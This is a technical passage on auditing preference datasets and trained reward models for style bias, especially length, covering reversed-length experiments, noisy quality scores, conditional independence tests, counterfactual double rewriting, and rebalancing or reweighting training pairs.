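In some datasets the better response is almost always longer, and no analysis of the existing labels can separate length from quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a dataset of legal work in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses to 30 tasks that were excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including precision and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons between responses at different levels.

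The lawyers chose the response from the higher level 66.9% of the time, but that response was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, with only about 11 exceptions. A regression on this dataset would produce separate coefficients for length and quality, but they would depend almost entirely on those 11 comparisons and the model's functional form.

The higher-level response won 64.0% of comparisons in the quarter with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, which seemed to suggest that length didn't matter. Yang and colleagues also reversed the lengths.

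They kept each excellent response and generated a new lower-level response to compare it with. The target length for the new response was 2w_E − w_B words, where w_E is the length of the excellent response and w_B is the length of the response it was originally paired with. For example, an excellent response of 1,000 words that was first paired with one of 600 words was now paired with one of about 1,400. The gap in length stayed about the same but changed direction, and the instructions about quality did not change. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons, each matched to one they had made before.

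| Comparison | Number | Excellent response wins, original lengths | Excellent response wins, reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall win rate fell by 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 41.1. Lawyers who had favoured the excellent responses now chose them less than half the time. They may care which response is longer but not by how much, which would explain why the size of the length gap had seemed not to matter.

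To divide the original advantage between length and everything else, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent response as much as being shorter hurts it:

original win rate = 50% + Q + L

reversed win rate = 50% + Q − L

Here L is the part associated with length and Q is the rest. Solving gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so the excellent response would win about 57% of the time at equal length. Length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. This estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for Q's share runs from 5.8% to 56.5%, and the interval doesn't allow for similarities between comparisons on the same task.

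Yang and colleagues rightly don't call the 66% a length bias, because the new responses had hundreds of extra words, some of which may have contained useful analysis. If this extra content was worth 10 of the 26.7 points, L would be (26.7 − 10) / 2 ≈ 8.3 points instead of 13.3. If the extra words were padding that made the new responses 10 points worse, L would be about 18.3.

An auditor can better separate style from quality by rewriting responses to change their style but keep their content. This is fairly easy for formatting, because a list can become a paragraph without losing any facts. Condensing a response or making it wordier without changing its content is harder, so somebody who doesn't know the purpose of the study should check that both versions make the same points.

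It also helps to put the rewrite into the original pair, as in JudgmentBench, instead of asking people to compare it with its own source. Two nearly identical texts draw attention to the one thing that differs, and raters may then express a preference that had no effect on the original labels. Assigning raters at random to the original or rewritten pair rules out the possibility that their standards simply changed between the two rounds. Detecting a 10-point change in the win rate with 80% power takes about 390 independent judgments of each version, and a 5-point change takes about 1,570. (Researchers can also use rewrites to probe a trained reward model, but the results describe the model, not the people who labelled the data.)

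### When the quality scores are noisy

Matching and regression both depend on measuring quality well. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate why with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Controlling for recorded temperature removes the link between them. But when the researchers controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of their simulations. The ratings captured only part of the variation in temperature, and ice cream sales reflected some of the rest.

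In a preference dataset, quality is the temperature and length is the ice cream. Suppose that only quality affects the label, with a coefficient of β, and that style has a correlation of ρ with quality. The auditor's quality scores have a reliability of λ, meaning that true quality accounts for a share λ of their variance and random error accounts for the rest. In a linear model with style and quality on a standard scale, style then receives a false coefficient of

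βρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

Without quality scores, the coefficient on style would be βρ, because style stands in for quality. Controlling for the scores removes only a share λ of that association, which leaves βρ(1 − λ) in the numerator. The denominator is the share of the variation in style that the scores can't predict.

With ρ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6, the false coefficient is 0.16β / 0.904 ≈ 0.18β. Without adjusting for quality it would be 0.4β, so the adjustment removes only a little over half of the error.

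| Correlation of style with quality | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12β | 0.08β | 0.04β | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.26β | 0.18β | 0.09β | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.42β | 0.31β | 0.17β | 0 |

Collecting more pairs makes false alarms more likely, because the false coefficient stays the same while its standard error shrinks. With β = 0.5, ρ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6, a two-sided test at the 5% level would falsely detect leakage about 80% of the time with 940 pairs and almost always with 5,000. Even with a reliability of 0.8 and correlations of only 0.2, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false alarm rate of 25% for 30,000 observations.

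More reliable scores always help if the style feature has no measurement error, as with length. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that the false association then shrinks steadily as reliability rises. Westfall and Yarkoni found more false alarms at moderate reliability than at very low reliability, but they assumed that both variables were equally noisy.

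#### Estimating the reliability

An auditor can estimate λ by having a second person or model score a sample of responses. If the two scorers are equally reliable and make unrelated errors, the correlation between their scores equals λ. Fradkin and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.8, whose accuracy scores correlated at 0.76 with those of GLM 5.2.

The difference between two responses' scores is usually less reliable than either score alone. If a single score has reliability λ and the scores within a pair have a correlation of r, the reliability of their difference is (λ − r) / (1 − r). With λ = 0.76 and r = 0.4, it is 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. The reliability drops because subtracting the scores partly cancels the true scores, since an easy question gets two accurate answers, but doesn't cancel the scorer's errors.

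This allows a rough check on the length effect in the Arena votes, which has a coefficient of 0.39 on the log-odds scale. A straight line through the estimated effects of accuracy gives about 0.8 per standard deviation. Noise weakens that coefficient as well, so the false style coefficient is the observed quality coefficient multiplied by

ρ(1 − λ) / (√λ (1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6, this gives 0.8 × 0.25 ≈ 0.2, about half of the reported length effect. Noise could explain all of the effect only if the reliability were below about 0.37. The calculation ignores the curve in the accuracy effects and the other features in the model, but it suggests that the length effect is real and perhaps considerably smaller than 0.39.

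Westfall and Yarkoni recommend building the reliability into the statistical model. If nobody knows the reliability, they suggest repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values, so readers can see at which value the conclusion changes.

#### Scores that share the raters' bias

The formula assumes that scoring errors are unrelated to style. If the scorer also favours long responses, the error can go the other way. The scores then account for the raters' preference for length, and a dataset with leakage can appear to have none. Adding a second scorer with the same preference wouldn't reveal this, because the two would agree and reliability would look high.

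The medical ratings carry this risk, because a clinician who liked a response overall may have scored it higher on everything. So do scores from an AI judge, if the judge gives longer responses higher scores. Answer keys and software tests are safer. An auditor who has neither can ask experts to score plain-text summaries of the claims in each response.

### A limit on every test

Even perfect quality scores don't make the problem fully solvable. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) study tests of whether two variables are unrelated once a third is fixed. They prove that when the third variable is continuous, a test with a false alarm rate of at most 5% in every possible case has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given relationship, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

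The proof encodes one variable in the digits of another. Suppose a response has a quality score of 7.3 and a length of 412 tokens, and we change the score to 7.3000000412. The data barely change, but we can now read the exact length from the score, so length adds no information about the label once we know the score. If we do this to every response in a dataset with leakage, we get an almost identical dataset without leakage. A test that detects leakage in the first dataset will also report it in the second, where it is a false positive.

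Testing remains possible in practice because no real quality score works like this, but an auditor has to assume that style and the label vary reasonably smoothly with quality. The result doesn't apply if quality takes only a few values, such as correct and incorrect, since the auditor can then test each group separately and combine the results. It also doesn't apply if the auditor knows how style varies at each level of quality, as in an experiment that assigns styles at random.

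For continuous scores, Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure. In a preference dataset, it works as follows:

1. Predict the style difference d in each pair from the quality difference q, using any regression method.
2. Predict the label from q in the same way.
3. Subtract each prediction from the true value and multiply the two remainders together.
4. Divide the average product by its standard deviation and multiply by √n, where n is the number of pairs.

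Suppose response A exceeds B's length by 50 tokens more than their quality difference predicts, and raters chose A when its predicted chance based on quality alone was 40%. The remainders are 50 for length and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the choice, and their product is 30. If there is no leakage, positive and negative products cancel out across pairs and the final statistic is approximately standard normal, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With several style features, the auditor can compare the largest statistic with a simulated distribution of that maximum.

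The approximation holds if, roughly, the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the dataset grows. Flexible regression methods often achieve this when q is a single number. The test can still miss leakage that cancels out, for example if raters prefer long answers for hard questions and short answers for easy ones. It also doesn't correct for noise in the quality scores, which causes false alarms as it does in ordinary regression.

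### When length is what makes an answer better

Some people will object that controlling for quality removes a legitimate effect of length when the added length makes a response better and the response is chosen for that reason. The warning about ibuprofen, for example, made the answer better, and it couldn't have done so without adding words.

An audit for leakage should exclude length differences that come from useful content, because it tests whether raters reward extra words that add nothing to the answer. For example, if a longer answer about ibuprofen includes useful warnings, a reward model that detects them will already score it higher without a separate bonus for length. The auditor should still report the raw length difference.

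The noise problem also doesn't depend on the direction of cause and effect. Zoh and colleagues show that the correlations, and therefore the test, are the same whether the third variable causes the first, results from it or is only correlated with it. If length improves quality and the scores are noisy, some of that improvement will still look like leakage.

Holding quality fixed can also create a style difference where none existed. Suppose that quality scores rise with both length and humour, and that raters enjoy humour for its own sake but don't care about length. If a short response and a long one have the same score, the short one is probably funnier, so raters will tend to choose it and the auditor will find a bias against length. Adding humour to the regression would fix this, but only if the auditor thinks of it. Randomly assigned rewrites avoid the problem because they don't require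 matching responses on a score.

A harder version of the objection is that some people want long answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, while 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who more often asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. So at least some of the preference for length reflects what people knowingly want. If the dataset's owner counts meeting that preference as usefulness, a conditional difference in length isn't entirely a fault. The quality measure should then include how well the length suits the user, and the audit should test whether raters reward length beyond what suits the user.

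### What an auditor can say

The wording of a finding should match the method behind it. Suppose that in each case below, raters still favour longer responses.

| What the auditor did | What they can say | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the paired test on all pairs | "Raters chose longer responses more often." | Longer responses were better |
| Matched pairs on verified correctness | "Raters favoured longer responses when both were correct." | Longer responses were clearer or more complete |
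| Matched pairs on expert scores | "Raters favoured longer responses that these experts rated equally." | Noisy scores, or experts with different standards from the raters |
| Added quality scores to a regression | "Length predicted the choice after adjustment for these scores, assuming a reliability of at least λ." | Missing aspects of quality, or a badly shaped model |
| Generated new responses with reversed lengths | "Asking for more words changed which response people chose." | The extra words added useful content |
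| Randomly assigned rewrites with the same content | "Making these responses longer caused people to choose them more often." | Changes in content that the checks missed |

Only the last of these supports a causal claim about style, and that claim applies to the responses the auditor rewrote and the people who judged them. If the original raters were different people, the auditor also has to assume the two groups have similar tastes.

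If length stops predicting the choice after adjustment for quality scores, the auditor can say only that they found no leakage given those scores. To say that any leakage is small, they need quality scores from someone who doesn't share the raters' preference for length, and an equivalence test on the adjusted effect.

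## Whether a reward model will learn the difference

An audit of the pairs shows what a reward model could learn about style, but not whether it will. An auditor can predict the model's weight on style using a formula based on a few averages, then test the trained model directly.

### A formula for the weight on style

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model whose score is a weighted sum of style and quality features. It analyses DPO, but the same equations apply to an ordinary reward model.

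Each training pair pushes the weights in the direction of its feature differences, chosen minus rejected. At the start every pair pushes equally hard, so the weights move in the direction of the average difference. Later, pairs the model already orders correctly push less, and training converges where the pushes cancel. To solve for that point, Moya and colleagues replace the logistic curve with a straight line, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, which is accurate when score gaps are small.

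Their Theorem 4.1 gives two reasons a reward model may put weight on style. Chosen responses may differ from rejected ones in average style, or style differences may be correlated with quality differences. If either is true, the style weight is nonzero unless the two effects exactly cancel.

The full solution (their Equation 5) uses matrices, but it becomes simple with one style feature and one quality feature, each scaled so that its average squared difference is 1. For a reward model,

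style weight = 2(μs − rμc) / (1 − r²)

quality weight = 2(μc − rμs) / (1 − r²)

Here μs and μc are the average style and quality differences, and r is the average product of the two differences. The formula subtracts rμc, the style difference that quality alone would produce.

Suppose that style is length, r = 0.5 and μc = 0.5, so quality alone accounts for a length difference of 0.25.

| Average length difference (μs) | Raw test on the average | Style weight | Quality weight |
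|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Finds a difference | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Finds nothing | −0.67 | 1.33 |

If the differences are normally distributed with μs = 0.25, always picking the longer response is right about 60% of the time. A style-only classifier would detect that with 150 held-out pairs. But the length difference comes entirely from quality, so the trained model gives length no weight.

With μs = 0, chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average. But the chosen ones are better, so they should be longer by 0.25, and since they aren't, raters must have penalized length. The model learns a penalty on length half as large as its weight on quality, even though a test of average length would find no difference.

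So in this model the conditional difference determines the style weight, and the raw difference can mislead in both directions. Up to a constant, μs − rμc equals the average product in the generalised covariance measure when both of its regressions are straight lines.

If raters judge on quality alone and style rises linearly with quality, μs equals rμc and the cancellation is exact. Moya and colleagues treat exact cancellation as a coincidence that almost never happens, which is true if the averages can take any values. But a dataset without style-label leakage should show it, so the theorem is less discouraging than it first appears.

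### Why more pairs don't help

The formula does not depend on sample size, so more pairs from the same source give a more precise estimate of the same weights, including any weight on style. Moya and colleagues trained linear models on 200 to 50,000 pairs and tested them on data in which the relation between style and quality had reversed. As the number of pairs grew, accuracy levelled off just below chance. Improving accuracy requires pairs with different averages, such as the ties they propose adding.

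A reward model's weight on style does little harm while style and quality stay related as they were in training. That relationship may not hold during reinforcement learning, which changes the responses the model scores. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, for example, the answers more than doubled in length.

### When the raw difference matters after all

The formula's most important assumption is that the model can measure quality. A real reward model has to infer from the text whether a proof is valid or a drug is safe. It will make mistakes, so it has the same problem as an auditor with noisy quality scores.

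Let λ be the reliability of the model's internal measure of quality, with errors unrelated to style or the label. The style weight becomes 2(μs − λrμc) / (1 − λr²), which gives these values for the same two datasets.

| Reliability of the model's quality measure (λ) | Style weight, μs = 0.25 | Style weight, μs = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
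| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A reward model follows the conditional difference if it measures quality perfectly and the raw difference if it can't measure quality at all. Most models will fall in between, so an auditor should report both.

Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to choose between descriptions of two hotels. The right choice depended only on a hidden utility score, computed from things like price, distance and star rating. The descriptions also gave irrelevant facts, such as lobby size and number of employees, which the researchers had derived from the utility score. These facts did not affect the labels, so there was no leakage.

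The model was right 92% of the time on new pairs of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant facts no longer correlated with utility, and to 64% when better hotels were given worse irrelevant facts. Lobby size was presumably easier to use than the trade-off between price and distance. The dataset would have passed a paired test with perfect quality scores, but the model would still have learned the shortcut.

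Stopping training early also favours the raw difference, because the first steps follow the averages. In the example with μs = 0.25, the linear equations imply that the style weight rises to 0.19 before falling back towards zero. At that peak, the quality weight is only 0.62, compared with its final value of 1.00. Moya and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulation where choices depended on quality alone. The style weights rose above the formula's prediction, then fell, but were still too high after 15,000 steps.

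Other assumptions matter less for an audit. The straight-line approximation to the logistic curve is off by less than 0.02 for score gaps up to 1, but by as much as 0.12 for gaps up to 2. The formula also requires r to be below 1, because no amount of data can separate two features that always change together. Moya and colleagues' own reward-model simulation doesn't meet this condition. Its style feature differed only when one of the quality features differed by the same amount, so it offers little evidence about datasets in which the two can be told apart.

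The formula also leaves out what a model learned before training on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading reward models built on existing language models. Those built on Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion. Differences between base models persisted in reward models trained for the study on identical data with identical settings. These differences concern values, not formatting or length, but a preference for lists could persist in the same way.

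### Measuring reliance by rewriting twice

The formula depends on things an auditor can't easily measure, so the auditor also needs to test the trained model itself. Comparing the model's average score for responses with and without a style feature doesn't isolate the feature's effect, because those responses differ in other ways too. The correlations between length and reward in the 2023 models have this weakness.

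A counterfactual pair avoids the problem if the rewrite changes only one feature. In practice, a language model that is asked to change one thing usually changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting every response twice. To measure the effect of a list, for example:

1. Take a response without a list and have a language model add one, changing nothing else.
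2. Have the language model remove the list from that version.
3. Subtract the reward model's score for the second rewrite from its score for the first.
4. For responses that already have a list, remove it and then put it back, and again subtract the score without the list from the score with it.
5. Average the results.

The comparison is between two rewritten versions and leaves out the original response, so if the rewriter tends to tidy the text, that affects both versions.

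Reber and colleagues tested this using a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Based on this single rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then changed the opening back to "It was great", and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero.

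As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and simple averages got steadily worse, while those from double rewrites stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, simple averages showed much larger length effects than double rewrites did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a reward for length alone did about as well as the learned rewards in the 2023 experiments.

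Double rewriting gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions, and if they change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Typos fit the first condition well. Length often doesn't, because longer rewrites tend to gain facts and shorter ones to lose them, so someone has to check a sample. Apart from this check, the method is cheap, and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs about $60.

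### What four reward models had learned

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare reward models with people and with the models' training data. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork, which combines several preference datasets. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Structure and length are style features by most definitions, but vagueness and sycophancy are at least partly matters of quality.

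For each feature, they made 100 counterfactual pairs, and three people judged each one. They then calculated two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Reward models and people each have a skew.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of people.

A model can match people on skew and still disagree with them about individual pairs. The models' skew for sycophancy was close to people's, yet they disagreed with the majority on 41% of the sycophancy pairs. This rate of disagreement, called miscalibration, averaged 39% across all five features.

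The researchers also examined 2,500 of the training pairs. Among pairs where only one response had the feature, they counted how often that response was chosen.

| Feature | Chosen in the training pairs | Preferred by reward models after rewriting | Preferred by people after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Length | – | 60.1% | 33.7% |

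Structure has the larger of the two imbalances reported for the training data, but it also had the lowest miscalibration of any feature, at about 13%. Reward models and people both strongly favoured structured responses. Some of that agreement is automatic, because two judges who each favour structure 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs even if their choices were otherwise unrelated.

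The training data is close to balanced on jargon and leans slightly towards it, so the models could hardly have learned from it that people dislike jargon. The models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the jargon pairs. At the rates at which the models and people chose jargon, unrelated choices would differ on about 49% of pairs. The models had therefore failed to learn people's dislike of jargon, but they did not strongly favor it.

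An auditor who ranked these features by their imbalance in the data would therefore start with the wrong one. Small imbalances can also have large effects, as Zhang and colleagues found with lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated each feature with the judges' choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. If only one response in each pair has the feature and the order is random, people chose the response with the feature about 44% of the time, and the reward model chose it about 68% of the time.

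It is misleading to conclude, as the researchers do, that the features are nearly three times as predictive of models' preferences as of people's, because the human average combines strong preferences that point in opposite directions. People chose the structured version 89.5% of the time but the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. The differences for individual features are better evidence, and the gap of 26 percentage points for length is too large to attribute to sampling error, even with only about 90 pairs.

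The rewrites also have problems. The paper's example of added length takes a sentence about the benefits of exercise and adds a recommendation to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, which changes the content as well as the length. The appendix gives the same prompt for removing structure as for removing sycophancy, an instruction to remove agreeable language. This may be only a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt to remove structure, their figures for structure are unreliable.

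The mismatch between data and models has several possible causes. The 65.5% and 54.4% are raw differences, so quality may account for part of them. The people who judged the rewrites were not the original labellers, and may have different tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes people notice it more. Some of the models' preferences may also come from pretraining.

### Checking a trained model

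These results suggest a procedure for any reward model trained on the audited pairs.

To make **counterfactual pairs**, you can use prompts that were not in the training data and rewrite each response twice. The responses should include some that originally have the feature and some that don't, because adding a list may not have the opposite effect of removing one. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining reward models' preferences, also tests additions and removals separately and counts how often both shift the reward in the expected direction.

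The results of scoring the responses should include the skew and the average change in score, with its sign, because a negative effect also shows that the reward model relies on the style difference. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise wordiness.

**An auditor should check whether style can change the order of real pairs.** A 0.3-point change in score matters if the model usually scores chosen and rejected responses 0.2 points apart, but not if it scores them 5 points apart. *DynaCF* (2026) tests this by neutralising the style of the chosen response and leaving the rejected one unchanged. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.1 and the rejected one 1.4. If the neutralised version of the chosen response scores 1.2, the order has flipped. The flip measure in *DynaCF* also counts pairs that the model ranked wrongly before the rewrite, which an auditor should leave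 out. Because the method rewrites the chosen response only once, it is safer to restore the style in a second rewrite and use that version in place of the original.

**People should judge the counterfactual pairs without knowing which feature is under test.** If the model's choice differs from the majority's on about 40% of pairs, 100 pairs are enough to detect a difference in skew of about 18 percentage points with 80% power, and 400 are enough for 9 points. The auditor should also report miscalibration, since the model and the majority can have the same skew but differ on individual pairs.

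The reward model and the style-only classifier should label the same held-out pairs so that their accuracy can be compared. Using training pairs would inflate the reward model's score, because it may have memorised the exceptions to its rules, as Verhoeven and colleagues found. If the classifier scores 60% and the reward model 61%, the model has learned little beyond what style predicts. If the model scores 75%, it has learned something else as well, but it may still rely on style.

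A large gap between the model's accuracy on pairs the classifier gets right and its accuracy on the rest is weak evidence that the model relies on style. In the worked example with μs = 0.25, assuming normal distributions, a model that gives length no weight would be right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer response won and only 56% of the others. This happens because the winning response tends to be better by a wider margin when it is also the longer one. Only the counterfactual pairs can distinguish reliance on style from this difference in quality.

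The results for the data and the model can then be read together.

| Conditional difference in the data? | Reward model compared with people on counterfactual pairs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Favours the feature more | The model learned the raters' bias |
| Yes | Favours it about equally | The judges share the raters' taste, or the model did not learn the bias |
| No | Favours the feature more | The model measures quality poorly, stopped training early or inherited the preference |
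| No | Favours it about equally | No sign of a problem with this feature |

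## Rebalancing and reweighting the existing pairs

An auditor who finds a style difference worth fixing can start with the pairs already in the dataset. Rebalancing drops pairs until the style feature no longer predicts which response was chosen. Reweighting keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts in training. Neither needs new responses or labels, so both are easy to carry out. Deciding how much of the difference to remove is harder, because some of it may reflect quality.

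### Dropping pairs until the lengths balance

Singhal and colleagues balanced their three 2023 datasets by length:

1. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's length from the chosen one's.
2. Sort the pairs into bins 10 tokens wide.
3. Compare each bin with its mirror image. For example, compare the pairs in which the chosen response is 20–29 tokens longer with those in which it is 20–29 tokens shorter.
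4. Drop random pairs from the fuller bin until the two match.

If the first of those bins holds 600 pairs and the second holds 400, balancing them means removing 200 pairs from the first. Afterwards, the length difference barely predicts which response was chosen. This discards less data than deleting every pair that contains the feature, which removed 57% of the pairs in the filtering experiment on bold type and lists.

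The first row of the table is a ceiling calculated from how often the longer response won, and the other rows are results from Singhal and colleagues.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most pairs that balancing could keep | 89% | 81% | 74% |
| Reward model accuracy, before and after | 61.5%, 52.6% | 70%, 61.9% | 80%, 73.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, before and after | 0.72, −0.13 | 0.55, −0.09 | 0.67, 0.62 |
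| Answer length after reinforcement learning, original and balanced data | 230, not reported | 257, 148 | 94, 82 |
| Win rate of balanced against original | Not reported | 57% | 44% |

The balanced reward model was right on 52.6% of WebGPT test pairs, while always picking the longer response is right on 55.7%. With about 1,600 pairs, 52.6% is only two standard errors above chance. Some loss of accuracy was expected if the test pairs still favoured longer responses, but a result this close to chance suggests that the original model had mostly learned to prefer them.

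Balancing worked best on Stack. The language model trained with the balanced reward wrote answers of 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the simulated raters preferred them to answers from the model trained with the original reward. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack's technical answers had features other than length that were easy to learn.

On RLCD, the correlation barely moved. Singhal and colleagues think that reward models learn mostly from a few easy pairs, in which the chosen response was usually longer, and so remain vulnerable to length even after balancing. But the correlation alone doesn't show that a model rewards length itself, because RLCD's rejected responses were meant to be unhelpful. A model that learned to reward helpful detail would also score longer answers higher, even if it ignored length.

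Singhal and colleagues also tried keeping only about half the pairs, selected by how confident an earlier reward model had been about them. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, and the correlation on WebGPT fell only to 0.67.

### Weighting pairs by how predictable their labels are

Reweighting uses the style-only classifier from the audit. Let p be the probability that the classifier gave to the label the pair actually has. The pair's weight is

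w = 1 / (2p)

Pairs whose labels are easy to predict from style get weights below 1, and pairs that go against the usual style pattern get weights above 1. Training multiplies each pair's loss by its weight.

The classifier shouldn't predict labels it was trained on. If it has memorised them, p is close to 1 for every pair, so all the weights are close to one half and reweighting has almost no effect. Rotating the held-out prompts, as in the audit of a small dataset, gives every pair a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it.

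In a set of 1,000 pairs where only one response has a list, the response with the list might win 65.5% of the time, the rate in the sample of Skywork pairs described earlier. The 655 pairs in which the list won each get a weight of 1 / (2 × 0.655) = 0.76, and the 345 in which it lost each get 1 / (2 × 0.345) = 1.45. Each group then has a total weight of 500. If a reward model gives lists a small bonus, its weighted loss decreases on the first group and increases on the second by the same amount, so training does not favor the bonus.

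If the classifier's probabilities are right, both labels get equal total weight at every style difference, and a new style-only classifier trained on the weighted pairs can't beat chance. The total weight at each style difference also doesn't change, so unlike dropping pairs, reweighting doesn't shift the dataset towards pairs with similar styles.

#### What the two methods cost

Unequal weights make the data noisier, because the result depends more on a few heavy pairs. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give the same precision:

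effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Reweighting the 1,000 pairs with lists gives an effective sample size of 1,000² / 1,106 ≈ 904, or 90%. Dropping pairs instead would discard 310 of the 655 whose chosen response has the list, leaving 690 pairs, or 69%. In general, if the favoured style wins a share p of the differing pairs, reweighting keeps an effective share of 4p(1 − p) and dropping keeps 2(1 − p).

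| Favoured style wins | Weights | Effective sample after reweighting | Sample after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.91 and 1.11 | 99% | 90% |
| 65.5% | 0.76 and 1.45 | 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 0.63 and 2.50 | 64% | 40% |
| 90% | 0.56 and 5.00 | 36% | 20% |
| 98% | 0.51 and 25.00 | 8% | 4% |

Reweighting always does better on this measure, but the measure is only a rough guide to how well a large neural network will learn. Weights also lose their effect if training goes on too long, because a model that fits every pair perfectly has a low loss whatever the weights are. Reward models usually train for only one or two passes through the data, which reduces this problem.

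#### Calibration and large weights

The weights are accurate only if the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose the classifier gives responses with lists a 90% chance of winning when the true rate is 80%. The weights are then 0.56 and 5 instead of 0.63 and 2.5, and responses without lists get 69% of the total weight, so the reweighted data is biased against lists instead of towards them. To check calibration, the auditor can group the held-out pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with how often the predicted label was right.

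Even a well-calibrated classifier can produce weights that are too large to use. A pair with p = 0.02 gets a weight of 25, and pairs that go against a strong pattern are also the most likely to be labelling mistakes. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models already tend to memorise such exceptions. Capping the weights at 5 raises the effective sample size in the last row of the table from 8% to 48%. However, the favoured style then keeps 83% of the weight among those pairs, so reweighting only partly removes the bias.

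An alternative is to weight each pair by 1 − p, the probability of the label it doesn't have. For any given style, the ratio between the two labels' weights is the same as before, so the labels still balance, but no weight can exceed 1. Pairs whose style makes the label nearly certain get very little total weight, which may be sensible when the auditor distrusts them.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, use what amounts to a special case of this for DPO. Their length weight is

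w = σ(λ × (length of rejected − length of chosen))

This equals 1 − p if λ is the coefficient that a length-only classifier would learn from the data. But Xu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, so it may not match how strongly the dataset favours length. In a dataset that is already balanced, a pair with λ × gap = 1 would get a weight of 0.27 if the longer response won and 0.73 if the shorter one did, which creates a bias towards short responses.

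Mistral-7B, a small language model, reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the combined method, which also gives more weight to pairs the model already orders confidently. That was 8.7 percentage points above ordinary DPO, and its answers were 9.4% shorter. The gain comes from both weights together, so it isn't an estimate of the length weight's effect alone.

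### When equal style is the wrong target

Both methods so far remove the raw difference, whatever caused it. In the invented arithmetic dataset, the longer response won 70 of 100 pairs, although the raters didn't care about length. To balance length, we would have to drop 40 of those 70 pairs. If we drop them at random, about 4 of the 10 equal pairs that the longer response won remain, along with all 10 that the shorter response won. The shorter response now wins about 70% of the equal pairs, so balancing has created style-label leakage in a dataset that had none. Weights of 1/(2p) have the same effect. Under the earlier formula, a reward model in this situation gets a negative weight on length.

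Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this happens in practice because some prompts call for length. They contrast a request that begins "Explain to me like I'm five" with a narrow question about what gives garlic its spice. When they repeated the balancing experiment on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, another small language model, the reward model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%, a much smaller loss than in the 2023 experiment.

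Bu and colleagues also report that balancing raised the failure rate on "length-sensitive" pairs from 19% to 44% and lowered it on "length-neutral" pairs from 64% to 37%. They divided the pairs by which response was longer, not by what the prompt asked for, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If the length-sensitive pairs are those in which the longer response won, any model that stops favouring longer responses will fail on more of them, whether or not the prompts needed long answers.

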